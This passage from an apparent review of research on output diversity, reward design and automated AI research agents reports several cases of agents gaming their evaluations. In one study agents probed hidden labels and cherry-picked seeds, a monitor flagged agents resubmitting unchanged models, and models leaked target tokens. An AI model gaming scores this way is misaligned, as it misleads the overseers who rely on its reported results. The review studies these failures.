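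The preference stage removed almost half of the remaining diversity, as the theory predicts. But supervised fine-tuning had already removed 24.6 of the 34.6 points lost in total. Typicality bias acts on preference training, so it does not directly explain most of the loss. Some of the pretrained model's diversity was also of little use, because a model that strays from the poem scores well on this measure. Zhang and colleagues accept that supervised fine-tuning is needed to make the model follow instructions.

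*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) separates the effects of the training method and the training examples in another open model family, Olmo 3. It compares two branches of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, such as summarising, programming and writing stories. Both branches went through imitation, DPO and reinforcement learning, but with different data. The Think branch imitated reasoning written by two teacher models, while the Instruct branch used examples from a wider range of sources.

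| Branch | Change at imitation | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

Averaged over the tasks, DPO removed 23% of the pretrained model's diversity in one branch but only 4% in the other, where little diversity was left to remove. A third branch skipped imitation and DPO, went straight to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and kept 93% of the pretrained model's diversity.

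These results suggest that reward models are not the only cause. The Instruct branch also started from a copy of the Think model whose diversity had already collapsed, and training on broader examples restored a median of 40% of what was lost. A laboratory could therefore restore some diversity by changing the examples a model imitates. Human preferences may still have contributed indirectly, because teacher models such as GPT-4 had gone through post-training themselves, and their answers may already have been narrow when Olmo copied them.

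Part of the loss of variety came from removing mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of programming problems.

Story writing shows why developers might accept the remaining loss of diversity. Among 16 stories for the same prompt, the pretrained model produced the equivalent of 6.9 distinct ones, and the finished models produced about 2.6. Yet an AI judge preferred the finished models' stories in more than 97% of comparisons. A judge comparing two stories can't tell that a model keeps writing similar ones. Reward models in RLHF have the same limitation because they score one answer at a time.

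### Similar answers from different models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found too little variety between models for a laboratory to get around one model's narrowness by asking several. The study collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations. A model's own answers to a request were also often alike. In 79% of cases, their average similarity was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning.

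The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models gave exactly the same motto for a social media page. Jiang and colleagues do not determine the cause. It could be post-training, but the models' developers may also have used similar pretraining data or trained on each other's outputs.

The effect looks smaller under a stricter comparison. Answers to unrelated requests have similarities of 0.1 to 0.2, but two answers to the same request share a subject and often a format, even if their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect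 remains. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the unrelated answers as only a reference for the scale.

Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated Jiang and colleagues' best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. The share in the original data was 90.2%. Jiang and colleagues had described two groups of answers, rivers and weavers, but Schaeffer and colleagues found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones.

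Whether alternatives are rare or absent affects the remedy, because ones that already appear occasionally are easier to bring out than ones the model never produces. However, many of the rare metaphors came from answers that listed several. The 617 answers that chose a single metaphor were, as a group, less varied than an even split between two metaphors would be.

Time was also a topic likely to show collapse, since answers about it were among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Neither team collected answers from people, who might well choose rivers too. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) does include people, but for a different task, inventing products. Those working without AI produced the most diverse ideas of all the groups.

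This evidence suggests that running agents from three companies on a question may produce fewer than three independent lines of thought, although none of it measures research hypotheses directly. Copies of the same agent may have a similar problem. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) notes that groups of agents can converge too early if the way they interact encourages it.

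### Reward models and equally good answers

A reward model might also favour one idea too strongly for reasons other than familiarity. Any difference between its scores for two equally good ideas is an error that training will amplify. The error doesn't average out over many samples, because the reward model favours the same idea each time.

Jiang and colleagues tested how well reward models handle such cases. Preference datasets often have only a few ratings per answer, so the team collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests, and 25 judgements for each of 500 pairs of answers. They compared the average ratings with scores from six highly ranked reward models, language models and AI judges.

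The scores followed human ratings less closely when the answers were of similar quality or when raters disagreed about them. Jiang and colleagues conclude that current training methods assume everyone shares one standard of quality and fail to reward answers that different people like for different reasons.

The drop is partly statistical, because correlations tend to fall when the data include only similar cases. For example, height predicts weight much better in a whole population than among people whose heights are all within two centimetres of each other. Strong disagreement among raters also tends to lower correlations, because an average of 25 conflicting ratings is less certain and therefore harder to predict. Jiang and colleagues got consistent results when they varied how they chose the groups, but this does not remove either problem.

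A more direct test would take answers that raters consider equal and measure the gap between their reward model scores, relative to β. That gap determines how much training reduces diversity. For research, the test would also need raters who can tell when two hypotheses are equally promising, which is harder than rating two mottoes.

### Whether more varied ideas lead to better research

A narrow range of ideas can explain why agents fail at research only if variety helps research succeed. The best evidence that it does comes from a Meta paper, *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025), which studied 11,000 runs on MLE-bench. This benchmark consists of 75 machine-learning competitions in which agents can earn medals by matching the scores of good human entries. An agent typically began by drafting five ideas. The researchers recorded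 the kind of model each idea involved, such as a decision tree or a neural network for images, and measured variety as the entropy of these choices.

The entropy of an agent's first five ideas is zero if they all use the same kind of model and about 2.3 bits if they all use different kinds. Agents with higher entropy won more medals. Stronger language models, such as OpenAI's o3, averaged 3.5 kinds of model in their first five ideas, compared with 2.8 for weaker ones. The variety may not have caused the medals, because a stronger language model might both produce more varied ideas and write better code.

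Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore changed the variety of ideas while keeping the language model fixed. They ran DeepSeek R1 on 22 of the competitions with two scaffolds, ten times per task. They instructed the agent to produce different ideas in the normal condition and similar ideas in the altered one. In the altered condition, the share of tasks on which the agent tried at most two kinds of model rose from 40% to 70%, and the share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points on one scaffold and 8.4 on the other.

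The experiment is good evidence that forcing an agent to repeat itself does harm. It is weaker evidence that more variety than usual would help, because it only reduced variety. The altered instructions also dropped a request to start with a simple idea and move on to more complex ones. That change may have caused some of the lost medals.

Results from another benchmark, *FML-bench*, became less favourable to variety as the benchmark grew. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2025) first gave agents eight machine-learning problems, each with working code to improve. They measured how widely the versions of an agent's code were scattered around their average, and found that wider scatter went with larger improvements on several tasks. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) later expanded the benchmark to 18 tasks and ran six agents three times on each, using GPT-5.4 for all 324 runs.

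In the larger study, the same measure of scatter had a correlation of 0.09 with final performance, which was not statistically significant, and the number of distinct types of solution had a correlation of 0.01. Agents did slightly better if they moved far from the original code in a few consistent directions, but these correlations were also weak (0.12 for distance and −0.14 for the number of directions). The team tested twelve measures, and if these were independent and none mattered, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one would appear significant.

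Pooling the tasks makes the weak correlations harder to interpret. The average improvement was close to 0.9 on one task and about 0.01 on two others, so differences between tasks can hide differences between agents.

The value of variety also seems to depend on the problem. Zou and colleagues tested an agent that made one change at a time and kept it only if the score improved. It came first on tasks where small changes often helped, but sixth of the seven agents they eventually compared on tasks where small changes rarely helped. They then built an agent that worked the same way until it stopped improving, then explored several branches. This new agent had the best average, 0.208, compared with 0.193 for the next best.

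Improvements are probably rare in much open-ended research, so a variety of ideas may matter more there. But agents in both MLE-bench and FML-bench receive a score showing how well an idea worked. An agent without a score has to recognise the good idea among twenty, and more variety makes that harder. The agents in FML-bench also used the same language model and differed only in how they searched, so the results do not show what a model with a wider range of ideas would achieve.

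### How much variety prompting recovers

Zhang and colleagues found that much of the variety remains after training, which makes mode collapse a less serious obstacle than if the rarer ideas had been erased. In their method, Verbalized Sampling, the user asks a model for several answers and the probability of each. A request for one joke about coffee tends to produce the most typical joke. If the user instead requests five jokes with their probabilities, the typical response is a range of jokes, so the output is more varied. The user can also request only answers with a probability below, say, 10%.

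On the Tulu model, this method raised diversity after DPO from 10.8% to about 30%, or two-thirds of the pretrained model's level. In creative writing generally, diversity rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, and larger models gained more. The method needs no retraining and works on models whose weights are private.

For jokes, most of the variety gained from Verbalized Sampling may come from asking for several answers at once rather than from asking for their probabilities. In *Verbalized Sampling*'s human study, raters scored the variety of jokes from 1 to 4. Single requests scored 1.83, a plain request for five jokes scored 2.93, and adding probabilities raised this only to 3.01. The probabilities made more difference for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a request to list all possible answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers from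 GPT-4o, the plain list covered 92.8% of the possibilities, and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 77.6%.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at run time alone can't solve the problem, but they tested only one such change, which was to stop the Think models from reasoning before answering. This reduced accuracy and almost never restored variety. They did not ask for several answers at once. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changes to the prompt reliably increased variety in current models.

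More variety can also improve practical results. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 mathematics problems with each prompting method, then trained smaller models on the problems. The smaller models averaged 32.8% on three mathematics tests before training. Training on problems from single requests lowered the average to 30.6%, while training on problems from the best version of Verbalized Sampling raised it to 37.5%. The team wrote the request for variety, but a research agent would have to recognise when it needed to make such a request.

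An agent's usual practice of repeatedly revising its ideas can reduce their variety. In the product study, one agent revised its ideas to make them bolder. They scored 0.575 for diversity, compared with 0.739 when a person chose the problem and the AI proposed the solution. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* reports that this surprised the researchers, who had expected the bold agent to do well. Giving the model different personas and practical constraints did increase variety.

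The scaffold also matters for research ideas. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) compared several systems that propose research projects. The idea-writing stage of The AI Scientist, which carries out whole projects, produced the least original ideas when it ran on GPT-5.4, though they were among the most feasible. A new system that builds proposals by editing a graph of concepts from earlier papers proposed methods that scored higher on novelty. Part of the narrowness therefore came from the way The AI Scientist prompted the model for ideas.

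### The opening hypotheses in the shadow evaluations

The shadow evaluations give the most direct evidence on whether poor ideas caused the failures, and most of it suggests other causes. Both graders recognised their own early approaches in the agents' opening hypotheses. In the detailed grades that Kirgis and colleagues report, the Personas paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality, its best score, and 2 for quality. The TabPFN paper scored 2 for originality, its joint best, and 1 for quality.

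However, an agent's resemblance to the experts in its first approaches does not quite prove that it has a wide range of ideas, because a model that had collapsed onto typical ideas would also begin with what most experts try first. The TabPFN agent had some alternatives, but its six approaches may all have been very similar.

Researchers could test this by asking the agent for many more hypotheses at the start, with and without a prompt for variety, and having the original authors check whether their solution appears on either list. If it appears only with the prompt, mode collapse probably contributed to the failure. If it appears on both lists, the agent could already generate the idea but chose badly.

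A better list of ideas alone would not have saved the TabPFN project, because a seventh idea would have gone through the same hasty tests on artificial data.

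## Rewarding a model for research ideas that work when run

A reward model scores a research idea before anyone knows whether it works. Researchers can instead run the idea and use the measured result as the reward. That result doesn't depend on how the idea sounds, so raters' bias towards familiar text doesn't affect it. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that tests hundreds of ideas this way and trained a model on the results. They had reason to try this because earlier work had found that language models' ideas often convinced experts but proved ineffective when human researchers carried them out.

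### From an idea to a score

One language model, the "ideator", proposes ideas in plain words, and an automated executor tests them. The executor sends each idea and some existing code to a code-writing model, which drafts ten versions of the necessary changes. If a draft doesn't fit the existing code, the model receives the error and can revise the draft up to twice. The executor takes the first draft that fits, waits for free GPUs, runs the experiment and returns the score. In training, an idea whose code crashes earns zero.

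The ideas had to improve one of two AI training procedures. The post-training task was to raise the mathematics scores of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, starting from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The pretraining task came from the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that METR used to measure returns to spending. For this task, Si and colleagues fixed the training time at 25 minutes and used 1/loss as the reward, where the loss is the small model's error in predicting text.

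They call both problems open-ended because the ideator may propose anything from a new setting to a new algorithm. But both are scored by a fixed metric, so the ideator never has to decide what counts as an answer.

Measured rewards still need protection from cheating. During development, the models' changes repeatedly let the small model see the tokens it was supposed to predict, so Si and colleagues locked the evaluation settings and made the small model predict one token at a time.

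The reward also depends on which model writes the code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 84% of its own post-training ideas to run, but GPT-5 got 42% of the same ideas to run. A reward of zero can therefore mean that the idea was bad or that the idea was good but the model couldn't implement it.

### Searching with the results

Si and colleagues first used the scores for evolutionary search, which leaves the ideator's weights unchanged. In each round, the prompt included ideas from earlier rounds. The ideator generated some new ideas by combining earlier ones that beat the baseline, and others that had to differ from those already tried. The search ran for ten rounds, with 50 ideas per round on the post-training task and 80 on the pretraining task.

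| | Post-training: accuracy | Pretraining: time to reach the target loss |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best idea from search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The human result for post-training came from a student in a Stanford course that assigned the same problem. The search's lead of 0.6 points is too small to mean much, because its winning idea was chosen from about 500 using the same test problems that produced the reported score. The search was far behind the human record on pretraining. Some of its progress there may also have been recall, since METR found that models given an early version of the speedrun code could already draw on later solutions.

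The feedback helped the ideator. GPT-5 found better ideas in three rounds of search than in 240 independent attempts. But only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving over the ten rounds, while GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early. Sonnet's winning post-training idea came from precisely tuning settings.

### Training raised the average idea but not the best one

The researchers then used the same scores to train an ideator, Qwen3-30B, by reinforcement learning, again with the GRPO algorithm. The model writes a group of ideas for each prompt, and training makes ideas that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

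On the post-training task, the average accuracy rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds of 256 ideas. On the pretraining task, the average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds of 128 ideas. The score of the best idea in each round went up and down without a clear trend on either task.

Even after training, both averages were below what the unmodified baseline code would have earned (48% on one task and 0.307 on the other). Crashed ideas lowered the averages. If every idea that ran had only matched the baseline, a rise in the share of ideas that ran from 63% to 80% would account for the whole gain in pretraining, and a rise from 53% to 71% would account for the gain in post-training. Real ideas scored above and below the baseline, but the calculation shows how much reward the model could earn just by avoiding crashes.

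The model's behaviour fits this explanation. At the start of the pretraining run, 51 of 128 ideas involved either swapping one normalisation method for another or averaging the weights of several saved checkpoints. By the end, 119 of 128 involved one of these two simple changes. The model's reasoning also became much shorter. In the first 20 rounds, ideas that followed long reasoning crashed more often, probably because they were more complicated.

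Averaging checkpoints is a good idea, and Opus 4.5's best pretraining recipe included it. But after a few tests, there is little to learn from proposing it again.

Si and colleagues tried three remedies and stopped each early for lack of a clear gain:

- They showed the model ideas from the previous round, which made no significant difference.
- They added a reward for length, which kept the reasoning long but didn't raise the total reward. They capped the bonus at 0.3 to stop it from dominating, but the average idea initially earned only about 0.25 for accuracy, so the bonus was still large.
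- They penalised similarity to earlier ideas, which preserved variety. Scores rose, but no faster than in the main run.

The search used larger and stronger models than Qwen3-30B and also showed them earlier results, so this comparison doesn't show that search is better than training for a given model. Comparing the trained Qwen model with its starting point is more informative. The trained model produced roughly 10,000 ideas on one task and 8,700 on the other, but its best idea didn't improve.

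Testing each pretraining idea used eight GPUs for up to 25 minutes, so 68 rounds could take about 29,000 GPU-hours, almost ten times the budget of an agent in InnovationEval.

### Why an accurate reward can train the wrong habit

The scores in this experiment were accurate enough to find good ideas. The problem is that ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average score. Suppose one policy (a way of proposing ideas) always gains 1 point, and another gains 10 points in 5% of tries and nothing otherwise. The first averages 1 point per try and the second 0.5, so training favours the first.

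A researcher who can test many ideas and keep the best would prefer the second, because 50 tries have a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of including at least one 10-point idea.

| Number of tries | Expected best, safe policy | Expected best, risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 9.2 |

Training can eliminate the risky policy even though it is already better with three tries. In a group that mixes both kinds of idea, 19 out of 20 risky ideas get no reward and become less likely. The rare success becomes much more likely, but on average this doesn't offset the failures. A small group may contain no successful risky idea, and then every risky idea in it becomes less likely.

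For everyday use, the safe policy may well be right, because someone who asks for a bug fix usually wants the first answer to work. In research, one discovery can justify a hundred failures, as long as somebody can recognise the discovery.

### Rewarding the best of several tries

One remedy is to train for the result that matters. The max@k objective is the expected best score among k tries:

J_k = E[max(r₁, r₂, …, r_k)]

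With k = 1, this measure is the ordinary average. With larger k, an attempt helps only if it raises the best score in its set. If nine attempts score 1 and one scores 10, removing the 10 would lower the best score by 9, while removing any one of the others would not change it. When answers are either right or wrong, the same measure is called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right.

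*The Best of N Worlds* (2025) derives a way to train on max@k directly and applies it to programming. A continuous reward was crucial there, presumably because it lets the model learn from partial success. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026), training on mathematics problems for the best of four attempts rather than the best of two raised the success rate on 256 attempts but lowered it on a single attempt, for both Llama and Qwen models. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that learning for the best of K is generally K times more demanding than ordinary reinforcement learning.

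A second approach keeps every attempt in the calculation but gives high scores much more weight. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, maximise

log E[exp(c · r)]

where r is the reward and c is a positive number. A small c gives almost the same preferences as the average, and a very large c leaves only the maximum. In the example above, dividing the result by c puts it back into points. With c = 0.1, the safe policy is worth 1 point and the risky one 0.82. With c = 0.5, the risky one is worth 4.25. Yuksekgonul and colleagues adjust c during training, because a large value early on makes training unstable and a small one later gives too little signal.

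TTT-Discover trains a model on a single problem while the model is trying to solve it. The model is gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and a run makes 25,600 attempts and costs about $500. The method also reuses earlier solutions as starting points, favouring those that led to the best results. One problem was to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a GPU. The best human kernel took 1,371 microseconds. The researchers switched off parts of the method to see what each contributed.

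| Training objective | Reuses earlier solutions | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| High scores weighted | Yes | 1,203 |
| Average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| No training | Yes | 2,061 |
| High scores weighted | No | 5,274 |
| Average reward | No | 5,329 |
| No training | No | 5,352 |

Training on the average score was barely better than no training, as in the experiment by Si and colleagues. Weighting the high scores cut the time by over 40% when the model could build on earlier solutions, but would have achieved almost nothing otherwise. The table covers one problem, with one run per row, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have helped the weaker versions.

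TTT-Discover also set records on mathematical problems and in a programming contest, though on another kernel problem it did not clearly beat the best human entry. All these problems have a continuous score that a program can compute. The trained model needs to solve only the problem it is trained on, so the records don't show that it became better at research in general.

### Whether verifiable rewards teach anything new

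Perhaps training didn't improve the best idea because reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to produce answers it could already produce. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning by comparing models before and after training with verifiable rewards. Both were given up to hundreds of attempts at each problem.

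The trained models did better with one attempt, but their starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was ahead by about 9% at 128 attempts.

Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while lowering its success rate over many attempts. Suppose a model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on one attempt rises from 6% to 45%. With 128 attempts per problem, the original model solves 96% of the problems on average, while the trained model solves only 50% because it can no longer solve B.

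Lucky guesses could have inflated the starting models' scores, since wrong reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved in one test. The starting model had at least one sound argument for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. They also found that the starting models could already have produced the trained models' solutions, but that distillation from a stronger teacher did add new patterns of reasoning.

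*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) challenges the conclusion by following individual problems through training. The model learned to solve some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts, including some from a benchmark outside the training data. As training continued, losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains, so the total number of problems it could solve could fall even while it learned to solve new ones. When the researchers trained the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, it outperformed the starting model on difficult benchmarks when both had 256 attempts per problem.

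Results from November 2026 have not settled the matter:

- *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) tries to reconcile the two sides. It finds that a model's internal representations hardly change during this kind of training, which mostly improves easy problems. Learning hard ones can extend what the model can solve, at the cost of forgetting easy ones.
- *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which answers a model gives, without reshaping how it represents errors in arithmetic.
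- *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its own result for sharpening "decisive", but the evidence is thin. After training, the share of problems solved in 64 attempts fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Those are the fractions 20/30 and 19/30, so the drop may be a single problem.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. If training raises its success rate to one in ten, one researcher can call this a new ability and another can call it sharpening of an existing one. The distinction hardly matters to someone who can make only 20 attempts.

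*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that, without outside exploration, training mainly reweights what the model already produces. If the model never tries a certain kind of experiment, no reward can reinforce it. This matters especially for research, where the useful idea may be one the model almost never proposes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) defends one way around this limit, using a curriculum to lead the model to hard problems.

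Most of this evidence comes from small open models and from problems with a known answer. Yue and colleagues suggest that more training and multi-turn interaction with an environment might change the result. Frontier agents get much of their training through such interaction, so the sharpening result may not apply to them.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

Feedback can also improve research without changing the model. Anthropic has tested this in two studies of "automated alignment researchers", its name for agents that work on making AI systems behave as intended. It presented the first study in *Automated Alignment Researchers* in April 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, who describe the study in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising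 an AI more capable than themselves.

The score was the share of the performance gap between the weak and strong models that a method recovered. If the weak model scores 60, and the strong model scores 80 when trained on correct labels, a method that brings the strong model to 70 using the weak model's labels has recovered 0.5 of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

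The 0.97 result may be inflated because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored best. Others worked out hidden labels by changing one answer at a time and checking how the score changed. The best method also worked on new mathematics and programming data, but another worked only on the mathematics. When the team tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was no larger than the noise.

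The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), is more useful here because it used Opus 4.8, the model that failed both shadow evaluations. The researchers asked it to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks.

For each behaviour, four agents surveyed the literature. Five others then spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods. An agent had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing any result, and could not revise the paper afterwards. A monitor checked the code, and the agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the model on three to five safety benchmarks, and all five agents could see the scores.

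The main score was the geometric mean of progress on each benchmark, measured as a share of the distance to a perfect score. A method that closed 80% of the distance on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, so the agents had to make progress on every benchmark. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten behaviours, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These checks matter because a run tried about 150 methods, so some could have scored well by luck.

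Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for seven of the behaviours from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers got only one try and never saw a score, whereas the agents could revise. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison.

The two studies found different effects from human guidance. In the April study, agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few approaches, and giving each agent a different direction led to faster progress and a better final result. In the August study, starting from a researcher's idea made no difference, even when the five agents started from five different ideas. The agents again converged, with 98% of methods for sycophancy following the same basic approach, but runs with a wider range of ideas did no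 better. The later agents used a newer model and shared a literature survey, and either might explain why they didn't need the guidance.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance, much like the agents in InnovationEval. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

### The same model with and without a score

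Graders gave Opus 4.8's open-ended papers 1 and 2 out of 6, but the model made progress on every problem in Anthropic's August study. It can therefore propose training methods, build them and improve them over many rounds. On two of the behaviours, the agents also dropped a training method that wasn't working and switched to one that scored better. The agents in the shadow evaluations rarely changed approach in this way.

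Feedback during the task is a plausible reason. An agent in the August study could see which of two methods was better after about half an hour of training. The verdicts in the TabPFN run never changed, so they gave no such guidance.

Other things differed besides the score. Anthropic's researchers had already chosen the problem, the benchmarks and an experiment length that allowed quick progress. Each attempt began in a fresh session with a file of notes, which may have prevented the loss of instructions that Kirgis and colleagues saw. The agents also learned from one another. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared results in a test on sycophancy, the best score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though they ran each version only once. A cleaner test would keep all these conditions and hide only the scores. The "messy" tasks in TasteVal come closest to this, and hiding the score there roughly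 halved Opus 5.0's compute multiplier.

Feedback seems to help a model only if the model can already use it. In InnovatorBench, Wu et al. gave agents built on earlier models an immediate score after each of up to four submissions, but the agents were still impatient.

Both trials used the same Opus 4.8 weights, so they don't show how training affected the model. Its training may have left it worse at unscored research, or such research may be harder.

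## Training on rubrics and citations as rewards for research quality

If research agents fail because of poor reward models, a model trained on a better reward should do better research after the same amount of training. Testing every idea to compute that reward is expensive, and in medicine no simulator can replace a trial on patients. Two teams instead built rewards from the published literature, one using the contents of papers and the other their citation counts.

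### Turning papers into marked exercises

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) trained models to write research plans. Each plan explains how to reach a given goal in up to 750 words, and the model runs no experiments.

The exercises came from papers accepted at NeurIPS and ICLR. A language model read each paper and picked out up to three insights. For each insight, it described the problem the researchers had faced before they had it, including any constraints, wrote 15 criteria that a good plan should meet, and summarised the paper's own solution. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, chose the best exercise from each paper and cut its criteria to ten. This produced 6,872 training goals in machine learning. The team built similar sets from medical papers and from preprints in eight subjects.

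One goal was to find an automatic way to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Some of the rubric's criteria repeat constraints in the goal, such as the requirement to work without human help. Others are not stated in the goal, so the model has to infer them. For example, the plan must explore a wide range of uses for each tool and include a rule for when to stop editing.

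The grader is a frozen copy of the model from before training. It is given the criteria and the summarised solution, while the model writing the plan gets only the goal. For each criterion, the grader checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific, having no overlooked flaws and avoiding unnecessary cost. A criterion counts as met only if the grader finds no violation. The reward is the share of criteria met, minus one if the plan exceeds the word limit.

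A model can learn from grades given by a copy of itself because the copy has the grading criteria. Checking whether a plan has a stopping rule is easier than realising that it needs one. Kirgis and colleagues suspected a similar gap between checking and writing when AI reviewers found faults that their agents never fixed. Goel and colleagues create the gap deliberately by giving the grader information that the writer lacks.

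### What experts preferred after training

Goel and colleagues tested their main model, Qwen3-30B, on 100 new goals. They asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare the plans it wrote before and after training, and three experts spent up to 45 minutes on each goal. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons, and its average score was 7.89 out of 10, up from 7.31 before training. When all three experts agreed, they chose the trained model's plan 31 times and the original model's plan twice.

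| What the experts compared | Share preferring the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Meets the requirements of the goal | 77.1% |
| Would probably lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Investigates the question more soundly | 72.5% |
| Makes clear what to do | 43.7% |
| Is feasible and avoids needless complexity | 36.4% |

The low score for feasibility probably comes from a fault in the reward. As training went on, the frozen grader rated the plans increasingly economical, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated them less economical. The model was learning to satisfy a grader that was bad at recognising waste, and the experts noticed the result. This is fairly direct evidence that weaknesses in a reward can affect how a model plans research.

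No human evidence is available for the medical plans or the preprints. Three AI judges scoring with the rubrics found improvements in both areas too, and training on medical papers also raised scores on machine-learning goals by 15%. But when the same judges instead chose the better of two plans, Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the trained model's plan less than 30% of the time in both areas, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred it in 56% to 69% of comparisons.

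### Changing the reward and keeping the model

The expert study did not hold compute equal, because only one of the two models had the extra training. It shows that the model learned something useful from this reward, but not that a different reward would have taught it less. Goel and colleagues came closer to testing that by training copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, in different ways and having Claude Sonnet 4 grade the copies' plans.

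| Training | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0% |
| Imitating the summarised solutions | 3.4% |
| Reward based on the general guidelines only | 20.9% |
| Reward based on the goal's own criteria only | 19.8% |
| Reward based on both | 29.7% |

Removing either half of the reward lowered performance by nine or ten percentage points, as the reward-model explanation predicts. The team compared the best checkpoint from each run, which was step 200 for the full reward and step 100 for the two partial ones. More training on a partial reward would therefore probably not have closed the gap.

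The marking favoured the full reward because Claude Sonnet 4 used the same criteria and guidelines as the training grader. As a check, Goel and colleagues had AI judges compare the plans using the instructions written for the human experts. The judges preferred the full-reward plans to those from the partial rewards in 63% and 69% of comparisons, but on feasibility they preferred them in only 16% and 29%.

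Training the model to imitate summarised solutions made it perform worse than it did without training. It copied their style, down to the opening word, but failed to meet requirements stated in the goal. The summaries were often vague and met only 24.1% of the criteria themselves. Still, the training method mattered as well as the data, because the same papers improved the model when they were used to supply the reward instead of examples to copy.

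### When a higher score means worse work

After about 120 steps of training the 30-billion-parameter model, the frozen grader's scores kept rising, but Claude Sonnet 4's scores began to lag behind. The later plans contained more unnecessary detail, which may have inflated the frozen grader's scores. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100. They call this problem overoptimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the point where raising the score used in training lowers the true reward.

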